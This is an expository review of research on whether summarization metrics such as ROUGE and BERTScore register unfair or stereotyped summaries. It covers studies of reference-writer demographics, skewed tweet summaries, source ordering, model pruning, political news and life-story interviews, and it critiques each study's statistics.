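References can be skewed by who writes them as well as by the writers' instructions. Jørgensen and Søgaard (2021), in *Evaluation of Summarization Systems across Gender, Age, and Race*, tested this on the opening paragraphs of 975 Wikipedia biographies, 700 of men and 275 of women. They asked US-based crowd workers to pick the three most important sentences of a biography. Women wrote 53% of the resulting 1,185 summaries, and about three-quarters of the writers were white. Jørgensen and Søgaard then used the summaries as references to score MatchSum, a leading system at the time that also selects sentences.

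| Reference writers | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.436 | 0.347 |
| White women | 0.418 | 0.338 |
| Other women | 0.371 | 0.291 |
| Other men | 0.347 | 0.254 |

MatchSum's ROUGE-1 score varied by up to 0.089 depending on whose summaries served as the reference. That is almost as large as its 0.11 advantage over TextRank, a much simpler system published 16 years earlier, in 2004, although that advantage was measured on different texts, from a standard news collection.

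The writers copied sentences instead of composing their own, so the gap reflects which sentences they considered important, not their dialect or vocabulary. If they had used their own words, differences in phrasing could have widened the gap.

In a second experiment, crowd workers saw a summary by each system and chose the one they preferred. Most groups preferred MatchSum. Among women of 30 and over, for example, 56.5% chose MatchSum and 37.9% chose TextRank, with the rest giving no preference. But women under 30 preferred TextRank by 48.1% to 45.4%, and Black raters under 30 preferred it by 49.0% to 43.1%. Jørgensen and Søgaard looked for features that predicted these choices. TextRank included the biography's first sentence about twice as often as MatchSum did, which may have helped readers understand who the person was. TextRank summaries that contained negated sentences also appealed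 to these two groups.

The study has limits. Jørgensen and Søgaard mostly collected one summary per biography, so the groups largely summarized different texts, and some of the gap could come from the biographies. They had too few writers from most minorities to analyse them separately, so "other" combines Black, Hispanic, Asian and American Indian writers. They published scores by writer group only for MatchSum, so it is unclear whether a different group's references would have put TextRank first. They did not test BERTScore. One table of preferences by race has the same figures for white raters under and over 30, which looks like a mistake. The experiment is good evidence that a ROUGE score depends on who wrote the references, but weaker evidence of how much any particular group loses.

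### Would a wider panel of writers help?

One possible remedy is to collect several references from a more varied group of people, but whether this works depends on how the program combines the scores. Suppose a second writer summarizes the bus meeting as "Disabled riders said the stops are unsafe". Against this reference, the six-word candidate gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.15 and the 14-word candidate gets 0.67. ROUGE users can take the maximum score over the references, as BERTScore does, or the mean. With the maximum, the six-word candidate still scores higher despite its omission, by 0.75 to 0.67, because it keeps its score from the first reference. With the mean, the fuller summary scores higher, by 0.63 to 0.45.

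Even the mean can fail if too few writers mention the complaint. In a larger panel where each writer produced one of these two references, about a quarter would have to mention it before the fuller candidate scored higher. If the panel matched a town where one resident in ten is disabled, and only the disabled writers included the complaint, the mean would still favour leaving it out. Organisers could recruit more disabled writers than their share of the population, but that would shift the panel from proportional towards equal representation, and they would have to decide which characteristics to balance. *Fairness for Whom?* found that readers' sense of fairness followed political groups for election tweets but seemed to depend more on opinions for tweets about MeToo.

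A careless rule for combining annotations can leave the second annotator with almost no influence on the reference. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, found this in a collection of texts that two annotators had independently marked for personal data, such as names and phone numbers. When the annotators disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the software kept the first annotator's version 98.7% of the time. The first annotator scored 91.6 against the resulting answer key and the second scored 88.8, but they scored 86.7 and 86.8 against an independent expert's answers, so the first annotator's lead came from the answer key. The task was not summarization, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but a program that combines reference summaries could easily have the same fault.

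More references make scores more stable. *References Matter* (2025) tested this on three collections with several human summaries per document. It ranked the same systems repeatedly, each time with a different random draw of references, and compared the rankings. With one reference per document, ROUGE rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. On one collection of news articles, ROUGE with the maximum rule needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. BERTScore was much less stable on a collection that covered 12 genres, although that collection had only four systems to rank.

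Adding references from the same pool can make a metric more stable without making it fairer, because it averages out individual quirks but leaves any preference that the whole pool shares. *References Matter* varied which references were used but did not examine who had written them. Language models could supply extra references cheaply, but the same study found that their summaries were less varied than human ones, so they would be a poor substitute for people with different views.

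There is some evidence that people can write balanced references. In *Analyzing the Dialect Diversity in Multi-document Summaries*, Olabisi, Hudson and colleagues (2022) recruited ten volunteers of varied gender, ethnicity and dialect. For each of 25 topics, two volunteers read a set of 90 tweets and picked five to represent it. Software had labelled a third of the tweets as African-American English, a third as Hispanic English and a third as White English. The volunteers were not told about these labels, yet each dialect's average share of their summaries was between 29.5% and 37.4%.

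Even these balanced references did not make ROUGE a measure of balance when Olabisi and colleagues used them to score three systems that select tweets. The researchers also measured each system's representation gap, the largest dialect's share of a summary minus the smallest's. BERT-Ext and Longformer-Ext had the same ROUGE-1 score, 0.22, but their gaps were 0.04 and 0.17. TextRank had the highest ROUGE-1 score, 0.25, and a gap of 0.15. Three systems are too few to establish a general relationship between ROUGE scores and balance.

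One likely reason is that there are many ways to choose five representative tweets out of 90. On average, two volunteers' selections for the same topic had a ROUGE-1 of only 0.315, compared with about 0.23 between a volunteer's selection and a random one. A balanced summary can therefore easily share fewer words with a balanced reference than an unbalanced summary does.

### Comparing the summary with its source

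Another response is to discard the reference and compare the summary with the source, so that a reference writer's omissions don't affect the score. In the bus example, the complaint would then match the residents' own comments.

For ROUGE-1, however, this comparison has a serious flaw. Suppose two summaries of the same length consist entirely of sentences copied from the source, each used once. Every word in both summaries has a match, so *M* equals *n* and both get an F1 of 2*n*/(*m* + *n*), even if one contains only praise and the other includes the disabled riders' complaint.

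BERTScore can distinguish a summary that includes a minority view from one that omits it, but may prefer the one that omits it. If nine comments praise the route and one criticises the stops, a summary of the praise alone matches most of the words in the source well. Adding the complaint improves the matches for only a small part of the source. Long sources are also a problem, because the language models behind BERTScore can process only a limited amount of text.

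More sophisticated comparisons with the source do not necessarily solve the problem. Olabisi and colleagues also tried two metrics that need no reference. SummaQA removes words from the source and checks whether a model can fill the gaps by reading the summary. BLANC measures how much a summary helps a language model with language-understanding tasks. Neither tracked the representation gap. Both give higher scores to summaries that are informative about the source as a whole, and such a summary can still draw most of its material from one group. A metric can detect this only if it is given the group each part of the source came from and the share each group should get.

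## Do the scores fall when a group's views are left out?

The scores usually don't fall by much. When researchers have deliberately changed each group's share of a summary, ROUGE and BERTScore have tended to change little, even when one group lost most of its share. Comparisons between existing systems give more mixed results, partly because those systems differ in many ways besides whom they represent.

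### Summaries with a known skew

*Fairness for Whom?* contains the most direct test. The researchers took 50 tweets about the 2016 US election (17 pro-Democratic, 17 pro-Republican and 16 neutral) and generated 15-tweet summaries, each with a fixed political mix. Seven summaries had three neutral tweets each, and the other 12 tweets ranged from all pro-Democratic to all pro-Republican. Six more had five neutral tweets each, and the other 10 ranged the same way. Another eight summaries drew on 50 tweets about the MeToo movement, half by men and half by women, and ranged from 15 tweets by women and none by men to one by a woman and 14 by men.

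Every summary came from FairSumm, an algorithm that Dash and colleagues designed to produce fair summaries. FairSumm selects tweets that together cover the source well without repetition, so a tweet adds less value if the summary already contains similar ones. It must also meet a quota for each group. The researchers could vary the skew by changing only the quotas, keeping the algorithm and the number of tweets the same.

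Six readers who knew both topics read the original tweets and then rated each summary on a four-point scale from "very fair" to "very unfair". Most called the lopsided election summaries very unfair and the balanced ones very fair.

To compute ROUGE, the researchers collected reference summaries from balanced groups of people. Fifteen left-leaning and 15 right-leaning US crowd workers each picked the 15 most important election tweets. Five men and five women did the same for the MeToo tweets. Each summary's score was its average ROUGE-1 F1 over all the references.

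A summary with 12 pro-Republican tweets and no pro-Democratic ones scored about the same as a summary with six of each. The panel was balanced, so skewed references can't easily explain the similar scores, and the balance may have helped cause them.

Suppose each right-leaning worker randomly picked ten of the pro-Republican tweets, two of the pro-Democratic ones and three neutral ones, and each left-leaning worker did the opposite. On average, the 12–0 summary would share 12 × 10/17 = 7.1 partisan tweets with a right-leaning worker's reference and 12 × 2/17 = 1.4 with a left-leaning worker's, for a mean of 4.2. The 6–6 summary would share an average of 6 × 10/17 + 6 × 2/17 = 4.2 with any worker's reference. The two means are equal because the 12–0 summary's high overlap with one group's references offsets its low overlap with the other's. ROUGE-1 counts words instead of tweets, but averaging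 has much the same effect on it.

### How strong is the evidence against ROUGE?

The researchers also calculated how closely ROUGE scores correlated with the readers' judgements in each batch. They compared ROUGE with their own measure, which is based on how evenly a summary represents the opinions in its source. The last column below gives the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant at the 5% level for a batch of that size.

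| Batch | Summaries | ROUGE-1 with "very fair" ratings | Opinion measure with "very unfair" ratings | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election, 3 neutral tweets | 7 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Election, 5 neutral tweets | 6 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| MeToo | 8 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

None of the ROUGE correlations is significant. The researchers concluded that ROUGE cannot capture the unfairness that readers see, but the batches are too small to establish that. With seven summaries, an observed correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. All three correlations are positive, and pooling them as if the batches were independent gives about 0.59, which would be significant. The batches aren't independent, though, because the same six readers rated all of them and two used the same tweets and references. Most likely, ROUGE tends to be somewhat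 higher for summaries that readers consider fair, but the relationship is too weak to identify an unfair summary by its score.

Differences in tweet quality could also affect the ROUGE scores. To fill a 12–0 summary, FairSumm has to use 12 of the 17 pro-Republican tweets, including some weak ones, but for a 6–6 summary it can take the best six from each side. The lopsided summaries might therefore lose a few points because of their weaker tweets, not because they leave out pro-Democratic ones.

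The opinion measure did better. For this measure, the six readers first listed every distinct opinion they found in the 50 tweets. They then scored how well each summary represented each opinion: 1 for completely, 0.5 for somewhat adequately, −0.5 for inadequately and −1 for not at all. An opinion's representation score is the average of the readers' scores. The final measure is the Gini coefficient of these averages, which quantifies inequality and rises when a summary gives some opinions much more exposure than others.

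Two of its three correlations are significant. But the same six people supplied both the fairness ratings and the opinion scores, which probably made the agreement look stronger than it would have with separate groups. The Gini coefficient is also an awkward choice, because economists normally apply it to quantities that can't be negative, and these scores can be. The comparison with ROUGE is slightly uneven, since one measure was compared with "very fair" ratings and the other with "very unfair" ones.

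Scoring every opinion by hand takes a lot of work, so the researchers built an automatic version that needs no reference summary. It treats clusters of keywords that often occur together as opinions, assigns each source sentence to the closest cluster, and calculates what fraction of each cluster's sentences the summary includes. The Gini coefficient of those fractions had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the manual measure in every batch.

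### Why the MeToo readers did not notice gender

Readers judged the MeToo summaries mostly by how well they represented opinions, and their ratings were unrelated to the number of tweets by men and by women. Readers saw only the text of the tweets and apparently could not tell from it whether a man or a woman had written them, although they can usually tell which candidate an election tweet supports.

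ROUGE's highest correlation on the MeToo data, 0.64, was with ratings that took no account of the authors' gender. Even if ROUGE had matched those ratings perfectly, it would not have identified the summary that quoted 15 women and no men.

It also shows a limit of using readers as the standard. If men and women say similar things about a topic, readers miss little when a summary quotes only one group, but the other group is still left out. Dash and colleagues' annotators had reported that men's and women's MeToo tweets mostly differed, with women tending to support the movement and describe experiences of harassment, and many men complaining of false accusations. Those annotators had compared the tweets group by group, which the six readers could not do.

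### Existing algorithms with similar scores

FairSumm's quotas produced deliberately extreme summaries. Dash and colleagues had earlier tested eight ordinary algorithms that select tweets, with no quotas, on their full collections. Each algorithm produced a summary of 50 tweets, which the researchers scored against three human-made references. Two of the election summaries make a useful comparison:

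| | Pro-Republican | Pro-Democratic | Neutral | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional share of 50 tweets | 30.9 | 15.5 | 3.6 | – | – |
| LexRank | 27 | 20 | 3 | 0.367 | 0.114 |
| LUHN | 34 | 13 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.113 |

LexRank picks tweets that resemble many others, while LUHN picks tweets with clusters of frequent words. Their ROUGE scores are almost the same, but LUHN's summary has seven more pro-Republican tweets and seven fewer pro-Democratic ones than LexRank's.

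Dash and colleagues also applied a rule that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses to spot biased hiring. Under this rule, a group suffers "adverse impact" if its selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. LexRank selected 2.1% of the pro-Republican tweets and 3.0% of the pro-Democratic ones, a ratio of 0.68, which counts as adverse impact on the pro-Republican group. LUHN selected 2.6% and 2.0%, a ratio of 0.76, so the adverse impact was on the pro-Democratic group. ROUGE scores do not show that the two summaries lean in opposite directions.

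A single pair could be a coincidence, but the other algorithms show no clear pattern either. Skew can be measured by counting how many of a summary's 50 tweets would have to be swapped for another group's to make it proportional. Across the eight algorithms, the correlation between this count and ROUGE-1 F1 is −0.25 for the election tweets, 0.17 for MeToo and 0.27 for the tweets about the allergy drug Claritin. A score that penalised skew would have clearly negative correlations. With only eight algorithms, a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.71 to be significant, so all three figures are compatible with no relationship.

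Summaries that underrepresent a group sometimes score low and sometimes score high. On the election tweets, SumBasic had the lowest ROUGE-1 score and was the only algorithm to leave out neutral tweets completely. But the highest-scoring algorithm, a neural network called SummaRuNNer, included only one neutral tweet, when a proportional summary would have had three or four. On the Claritin tweets, an algorithm called DSDR matched the source's gender balance exactly, with 31 tweets by women and 19 by men, and scored 0.425. LSA scored highest, at 0.504, with 35 tweets by women and 15 by men.

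These algorithms differ in much more than their treatment of groups, so it is hard to attribute any difference in ROUGE to fairness. Dash and colleagues developed FairSumm and two other algorithms to meet a fairness target, which allows a cleaner comparison. Their summaries were comparable in quality to those of the leading existing algorithms, as measured largely by ROUGE. This suggests that summaries can be made fairer without losing much quality, but also that a developer who relied on ROUGE would have little reason to switch to a fair algorithm.

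### Changing the order of the source

A later experiment in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (Olabisi and Agrawal, 2024) changed the order of the source tweets and kept the algorithms the same. It reused the tweets from Olabisi's earlier dialect study, with equal numbers in African-American English, Hispanic-aligned and White-aligned language. Seven models wrote five-sentence summaries of each topic's tweets in their own words. In one condition the tweets were shuffled. In the other three they were grouped by dialect, with a different dialect first each time.

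The content was identical in every condition, so a robust summarizer should have produced equally balanced summaries. Olabisi and Agrawal measured balance by computing the similarity between a summary and each dialect's tweets, then subtracting the lowest similarity from the highest. ROUGE-L and BERTScore compared the same summaries with human references. The averages over the seven models were:

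| Order of the tweets | Gap between dialects | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| White-aligned first | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| African-American English first | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Hispanic-aligned first | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

In each ordered condition, the summaries were on average most similar to the dialect that came first. Putting the White-aligned tweets first more than tripled the gap, while ROUGE-L and BERTScore stayed the same to two decimal places.

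The averages hide large differences between models. With shuffled tweets, summaries by BART, a 2019 model, were about equally similar to all three dialects, at 0.40 or 0.41. With the White-aligned tweets first, the similarities were 0.64 for those tweets, 0.45 for the Hispanic-aligned ones and 0.41 for African-American English, but BART's ROUGE-L stayed at 0.15 and its BERTScore rose from 0.50 to 0.51. The gap grew most for BART and another model, PRIMERA, yet in all six of their ordered conditions BERTScore was the same as with shuffled tweets or slightly higher.

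One model, LED, which is designed for long documents, did show the drop in BERTScore that a fairness auditor would want. Its gap grew from 0.06 to between 0.12 and 0.17, and its BERTScore fell from 0.47 to between 0.39 and 0.44. But the condition with the largest gap had the smallest drop in BERTScore.

The most recent model in the test, Claude 3 Opus, was hardly affected by the order of the tweets. Its gap was 0.05 or 0.06 in all four conditions, and its summaries were always closest to the White-aligned tweets. Claude may have slightly favoured what those users said, but the result could equally come from its writing in standard English, which resembles White-aligned tweets in style whatever opinions it conveys. Because the gap is a similarity score, it can't easily separate the two explanations. This ambiguity matters less for the effect of order, since a model's preference for standard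 English can't explain why the favoured dialect changed with the order of the tweets.

### Making a model smaller

Developers also use ROUGE and BERTScore to check that a change to a model has not made it worse. In *Less Is More?*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) studied one such change, pruning, which removes some of a language model's weights so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. They pruned TinyLlama, Gemma and Llama 3 models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters and had them summarize political tweets and product reviews.

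They reported that heavier pruning generally made summaries less fair, and that fairness could decline while ROUGE and BERTScore stayed steady. A developer who pruned a model until its ROUGE score began to drop might therefore already have made it less fair. The GBLM-Gradient method, which removes the weights that the model's output depends on least, changed fairness especially sharply while quality remained stable.

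Quality also declined gradually as pruning increased, so quality and fairness often fell together, but some results ran against this trend. In one test on political tweets, removing 10% of Llama 3's weights with a method called Wanda raised the share of unfair summaries (measured by BUR) by 11 percentage points, but removing 40% raised it by only 2.

Huang and colleagues measured quality on collections with human references and fairness on separate collections, which they had built with equal numbers of items from each side. The results apply to the choice between models, but we cannot tell from them whether ROUGE falls when a particular summary leaves people out, because no summary received both kinds of score.

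For that choice, there is also some evidence in ROUGE's favour. Human raters compared pairs of review summaries by versions of TinyLlama that had lost 30% of their weights, and judged which summary better preserved the balance of positive and negative opinions. The researchers converted 100 such comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. For the four existing pruning methods, the human ranking matches the order of their ROUGE-1 scores under the same settings:

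| Pruning method | Fairness rating by humans | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | 1420 | 0.233 |
| Wanda | 1404 | 0.231 |
| GBLM-Pruner | 1375 | 0.222 |
| GBLM-Gradient | 1350 | 0.210 |

If fairness and ROUGE were unrelated, four methods would line up perfectly about once in 24 tries, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence. The differences are also small. The 70-point Elo gap between SparseGPT and GBLM-Gradient means raters would be expected to prefer SparseGPT's summary about 60% of the time. The highest human rating, 1451, went to a method the researchers designed with fairness in mind. It removes weights that respond weakly to the input but strongly influence the output.

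### Political news and 13 language models

Nannan Huang, who led the pruning study, also led the 2026 study of political news. That study is the broadest recent comparison, with 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Huang and colleagues built the FairNews dataset for it, with 742 articles about 181 events. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets each contributed at least one article on every event.

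They measured fairness in five ways. Their example of a badly skewed summary is about Robert Mueller's investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. The sources it summarised were divided equally among left, centre and right.

- **Neutralisation** is the percentage of sentences that a classifier labels neutral in tone. In the example, it fell from 38% in the sources to 10% in the summary.
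- **Equal fairness** is based on a classifier that labels each sentence left, centre or right. The measure subtracts the smallest share from the largest, so lower is better. The summary was 15% left, 20% centre and 65% right, a gap of 0.50.
- **Ratio fairness** is the distance between the political mix of the sources and that of the summary, so lower is again better. Here the classifier reads the whole summary at once, and its confidence in each label counts as that side's share.
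- **Entity coverage** is the share of the people, organisations and other names in the sources that the summary mentions. The example kept 8 of 74.
- **Entity sentiment similarity** compares the tone towards the two most frequently mentioned names. Negative sentences about Mueller rose from 5% in the sources to 67% in the summary, which gives a distance of 0.62. Despite the measure's name, lower is better.

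The 13 models varied widely in size, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, but hardly at all in similarity to the source articles. ROUGE-L ranged only from 0.145 to 0.168, and BERTScore from 0.532 to 0.589. Even so, the models with higher scores could still have been the fairer ones. Ranking all 13 by each measure gives the following rank correlations, where a positive number means that models with higher similarity scores also tended to be fairer:

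| Fairness measure | With ROUGE-L | With BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralisation | 0.38 | −0.03 |
| Equal fairness | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| Ratio fairness | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Entity coverage | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Entity sentiment similarity | 0.22 | 0.32 |

With 13 models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 to be significant. Of the ten correlations, only the one between BERTScore and entity coverage does, and one such result in ten could easily arise by chance. A real link is still plausible, because a summary that repeats more of the sources' names will match the sources more closely. The correlations for the two measures of political balance are weak and have no consistent sign.

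Some models ranked very differently from one measure to another. Gemma 3 12B tied for the highest ROUGE-L and was best on equal fairness and entity coverage, but came 12th on ratio fairness. Qwen 2.5 72B had the lowest BERTScore and the second-lowest ROUGE-L, but came first on neutralisation and second on equal fairness. It came last on ratio fairness.

The fairness measures are part of the problem. Equal fairness and ratio fairness rank the models in nearly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.68, so no similarity score could agree well with both. They probably disagree at least partly because one classifies sentences separately and the other uses the classifier's confidence about the whole text. Huang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to an inherent trade-off between different kinds of fairness. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 75 of the 181 events have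 exactly three articles, one from each side, and for those events an equal summary and a proportional one would have the same political mix. The labels are also rough, because each article is given its publisher's political leaning.

Choosing a model size by ROUGE-L would lead to nearly the same models as choosing by fairness. Huang and colleagues found that medium-sized models had the best overall balance of fairness in each family, and picked out Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On ROUGE-L, Gemma 3 12B tied with the 27B version for first place in its family, Qwen 2.5 7B came first in its own, and Llama 3 8B scored 0.163, just behind the 3B version at 0.165.

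Huang and colleagues compared random article order with putting a left, centre or right article first, and found no significant effect on fairness in any of their 195 tests. ROUGE barely changed either. Newer models may be less sensitive to order than BART was, which would fit Olabisi and Agrawal's result for Claude. But moving one article to the front is also a milder change than sorting 90 tweets into blocks.

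Huang and colleagues also tried prompts that asked for fairer summaries. The prompt that named each article's publisher and political leaning increased neutral language the most and reduced ROUGE the most. If that result is right, anyone selecting prompts by ROUGE would have rejected the one that most improved neutrality. However, the published ROUGE-1 scores for this prompt look odd. All 16 Llama scores, covering four models and four article orders, are 0.037 or 0.038 below those for the ordinary prompt. The differences would normally vary more when summaries are generated separately, so the scores need checking.

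Comparing models' scores also cannot reveal a skew they all share. When Huang and colleagues supplied equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, centrist content made up only 4% to 22% of the models' summaries, instead of a third. Gemma 3 12B and 27B both had a ROUGE-L of 0.168 over the whole dataset. But on the balanced articles, the 12B model's output was 18% centrist and 55% right-leaning, while the 27B model's was 9% centrist and 66% right-leaning.

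## Do the scores register stereotypes and distorted portraits?

A summary can discuss people at length and still misdescribe them. It may play down a woman's illness, say that a French athlete grew up in Japan, or describe a man only in terms of his addiction. Few researchers who study such distortions have computed ROUGE or BERTScore on the same summaries, but one team did and also asked psychologists to read some of them.

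### Life stories averaged by race and gender

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) used 154 interviews with Black and white Americans from a psychological study of adulthood. Each person had described their life as chapters of a book, in about 3,000 words on average. The researchers had agreed to keep the interviews on secure machines, so they could test only fairly small open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model wrote five summaries of every interview, each five to seven sentences long, about how the person finds meaning in life.

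Subbiah and colleagues compared each summary with the interviewee's own words, using the precision versions of ROUGE and BERTScore, which measure how closely the summary's content matches the interview. They averaged each person's five scores, then averaged those results separately for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. A lower ROUGE average for a group would suggest that the models strayed further from its members' wording, and a lower BERTScore average would suggest that they strayed further from what those members meant.

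ROUGE scores were similar for all four groups with every model, but BERTScore showed some significant gaps. To check what such gaps meant, three psychology students (one doctoral, two undergraduate) who already worked with these interviews read eight in full, two from each group. Two or three of the students then rated the accuracy of each interview's summaries from 1 to 4 and marked any racial or gender stereotypes.

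| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant BERTScore gaps | White men above Black men and Black women | White men above white women | Black men below all other groups |
| Accuracy rating, Black / white | 2.88 / 2.54 | 2.92 / 3.33 | 2.71 / 2.71 |
| Accuracy rating, women / men | 2.96 / 2.46 | 3.54 / 2.71 | 2.92 / 2.50 |
| Racial stereotypes, Black / white | 0.08 / 0 | 0.21 / 0 | 0.21 / 0 |
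| Racial stereotypes, women / men | 0.08 / 0 | 0.08 / 0.12 | 0.21 / 0 |
| Gender stereotypes, women / men | 0.08 / 0.25 | 0.08 / 0.33 | 0.12 / 0.33 |

The stereotype figures are the average share of raters who marked a stereotype. The psychologists found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black interviewees, and ROUGE did not register this difference. In Qwen's summaries, BERTScore was lowest for Black men, but every racial stereotype the psychologists marked was about a Black woman. An auditor who used the BERTScore gap to look for racial stereotypes would have started with the wrong group.

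BERTScore also differed from the psychologists' ratings of accuracy. With Llama 8B, summaries of white women had a lower BERTScore than summaries of white men, but the psychologists rated summaries of women 3.54 out of 4 for accuracy and summaries of men only 2.71. The groups don't match exactly, because the psychologists' figure for women includes Black women. Still, summaries of white men could have been rated more accurate than those of white women only if summaries of Black women averaged above 3.75.

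Llama 3B gives a cleaner comparison. The averages for white people (2.54) and women (2.96) both include the same two white women, so the difference comes entirely from the white men and the Black women. This implies that the psychologists rated summaries of Black women 0.84 points more accurate than summaries of white men. BERTScore ranked those two groups in the opposite order. For Qwen, the same calculation puts Black men 0.42 points below white women, which agrees with BERTScore.

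The evidence is thin for both the ratings and BERTScore. Each group's ratings rest on two people's life stories, and a figure of 0.08 would result if one of three raters marked one of four summaries. The raters gave the same answer 58% of the time, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). BERTScore showed gaps in six of 18 possible comparisons between pairs of groups, and chance alone would produce about two at the significance level the researchers used. The disagreements between BERTScore and the raters show that a BERTScore gap doesn't reliably show who has been misportrayed, but they can't establish how often it misleads.

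The gaps may also come from the interviews, since the four groups told different stories, possibly in different dialects. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the models interpret mainstream white English better, but they were surprised that white women often scored as low as Black interviewees. BERTScore's vectors may add further bias. BERTScore is also usually limited to about 512 word pieces of text, so unless the researchers split up the interviews, the scores compare each summary with little more than the start of the interview.

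### What the word lists added

Subbiah and colleagues also measured changes in emotional and psychological language. They counted words in categories such as family, work and leisure, used a dictionary that rates words for pleasantness, excitement and power, and estimated how warm and how competent each text made the person sound. For each measure, they calculated the change from interview to summary as 2(*s* − *d*)/(|*s*| + |*d*|), where *s* is the average for the person's summaries and *d* is the value for the interview. If family words made up 2% of an interview and 4% of its summaries, the change would be 0.67.

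These measures showed differences that a similarity score cannot measure. All three models made Black men sound warmer, and summaries of white men had the largest gains in competence. White men's stories also became more positive. Some summaries emphasized work more when describing Black women and leisure more when describing white women. Several of these shifts match the familiar stereotype of Black people as warm but less capable.

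The word-list results did not closely match the psychologists' ratings either. The psychologists rated summaries of men as colder than summaries of women for all three models, and rated women as more competent. Part of the disagreement arises because the word lists measured change from the interview, whereas the psychologists rated the impression the summary left. Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't align exactly, but see the same broad pattern of harm to Black people and men in both. Here the word lists are more useful than BERTScore because they identify a kind of change, which a reader can then check.

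A further test controlled for differences in life stories. The researchers added one sentence to the prompt, such as a statement that the interviewee is a Black man, and looked at how the core values the model listed for the same interview changed. For Black men, all three models became less likely to list self-awareness or some form of personal growth. Llama 8B became more likely to list hard work for white men and less likely to list it for white women. Since the interview stayed the same, only the label and random variation could explain these changes. The researchers did not use ROUGE or BERTScore in this test.

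### "Hatred for white people"

One Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few positive interactions with white people. A model summarized this as "hatred for white people", which seriously misrepresents the interviewee, who expressed no such hostility in the interview.

Suppose the summary had 120 words and "hatred" was the only one that did not appear in the interview. That word would lower the summary's ROUGE-1 precision by 1/120, or about 0.008. Averaging over the person's five summaries reduces the effect to 0.0017, and averaging over the roughly 66 Black interviewees reduces it to less than 0.00003. If the interviewee had used "hatred" about anything else, precision would not fall.

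A larger gap between groups would not help to find the harmful sentence. Qwen's lower BERTScore for Black men could reflect a few badly distorted summaries or a slight difference in nearly all of them, since both could produce the same average. Someone would have to read the summaries to find out which. Starting with the lowest-scoring ones might save time, but it would also turn up faithful summaries with unusual wording.

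Precision also does not fall when a summary leaves something out. The psychologists repeatedly noted that the models skipped or glossed over painful events. The summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. Another woman had talked at length about being molested as a child, but her summary did not mention it, possibly because developers train models to avoid such subjects. Another summary dropped a man's early academic success and presented his whole life as revolving around addiction. Recall would in principle fall with these omissions, but a summary of a few sentences omits most of a 3,000-word interview anyway.

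### Changing only the names in a news story

Averages by group are hard to interpret when the groups appear in different texts. Steen and Markert showed that such averages can mislead, using two standard collections of news articles. In the CNN and Daily Mail articles, words referring to women, such as "she" and "mother", made up 34% of gendered words overall, but 14% in articles about sport and 49% in articles about family.

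They then built a deliberately sexist summarizer, which chose the sentences with the most male words from sports articles and the most female words from family articles. It scored 0.02 on a measure of how far the gender balance of its summaries departed from equality, where 0 means unbiased. A summarizer that picked sentences at random scored 0.15. Adjusting for the gender balance of the articles lowered the random summarizer's score to 0.02 and raised the sexist one's to 0.10. But a third summarizer, which ignored gender and wrote more about sport than about family, scored 0.14, so it still looked worse than the sexist one.

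They solved this with counterfactual pairs, which are texts that differ only in a marker of identity. They took 683 newswire articles in which annotators had marked every mention of each person, and changed first names, pronouns and titles to make people appear male or female. In one set of inputs, each article had an equal mix of men and women. In another, everyone in an article was the same gender. Each set had 20 versions of every article, or 13,660 inputs. Seven models summarized them: two versions each of BART and Pegasus, which are built for summarization, and three sizes of the chatbot Llama 2.

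Steen and Markert measured three kinds of bias:

- **Inclusion bias** is a difference in the chance that a man or a woman in the article appears in the summary. If these probabilities are *p* and *q*, with *p* the larger, the score is [*p*/(1 − *p*)] / [*q*/(1 − *q*)] − 1, which is 0 when they are equal. No model scored above 0.04. The measure could detect bias when it existed: when the researchers told one Llama model to focus on women, its score rose to 0.71.
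- **Hallucination bias** is an unequal gender balance among people the model adds without support from the article. The scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, where 0.5 is the maximum. This means that men made up 81% to 94% of the invented people whose gender the researchers could identify. Many were famous men of the period, such as Mikhail Gorbachev. BART and Pegasus also attributed articles to real journalists who had not written them, mostly men.
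- **Representation bias** is any systematic difference between summaries of the male and female versions. The researchers replaced names and pronouns with neutral markers, then checked whether each summary was more similar to others for the same gender than to those for the other gender. By chance this would happen half the time. It happened about 61% to 62% of the time for BART and 52% to 55% for Llama 2.

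The researchers did not compute ROUGE or BERTScore because they had no reference summaries for the altered articles. But their test for representation bias used methods similar to both, comparing word counts in one version and vectors from a language model in the other. Comparing summaries with each other instead of with a reference could therefore show that gender made a difference, but not whether the difference hurt anyone.

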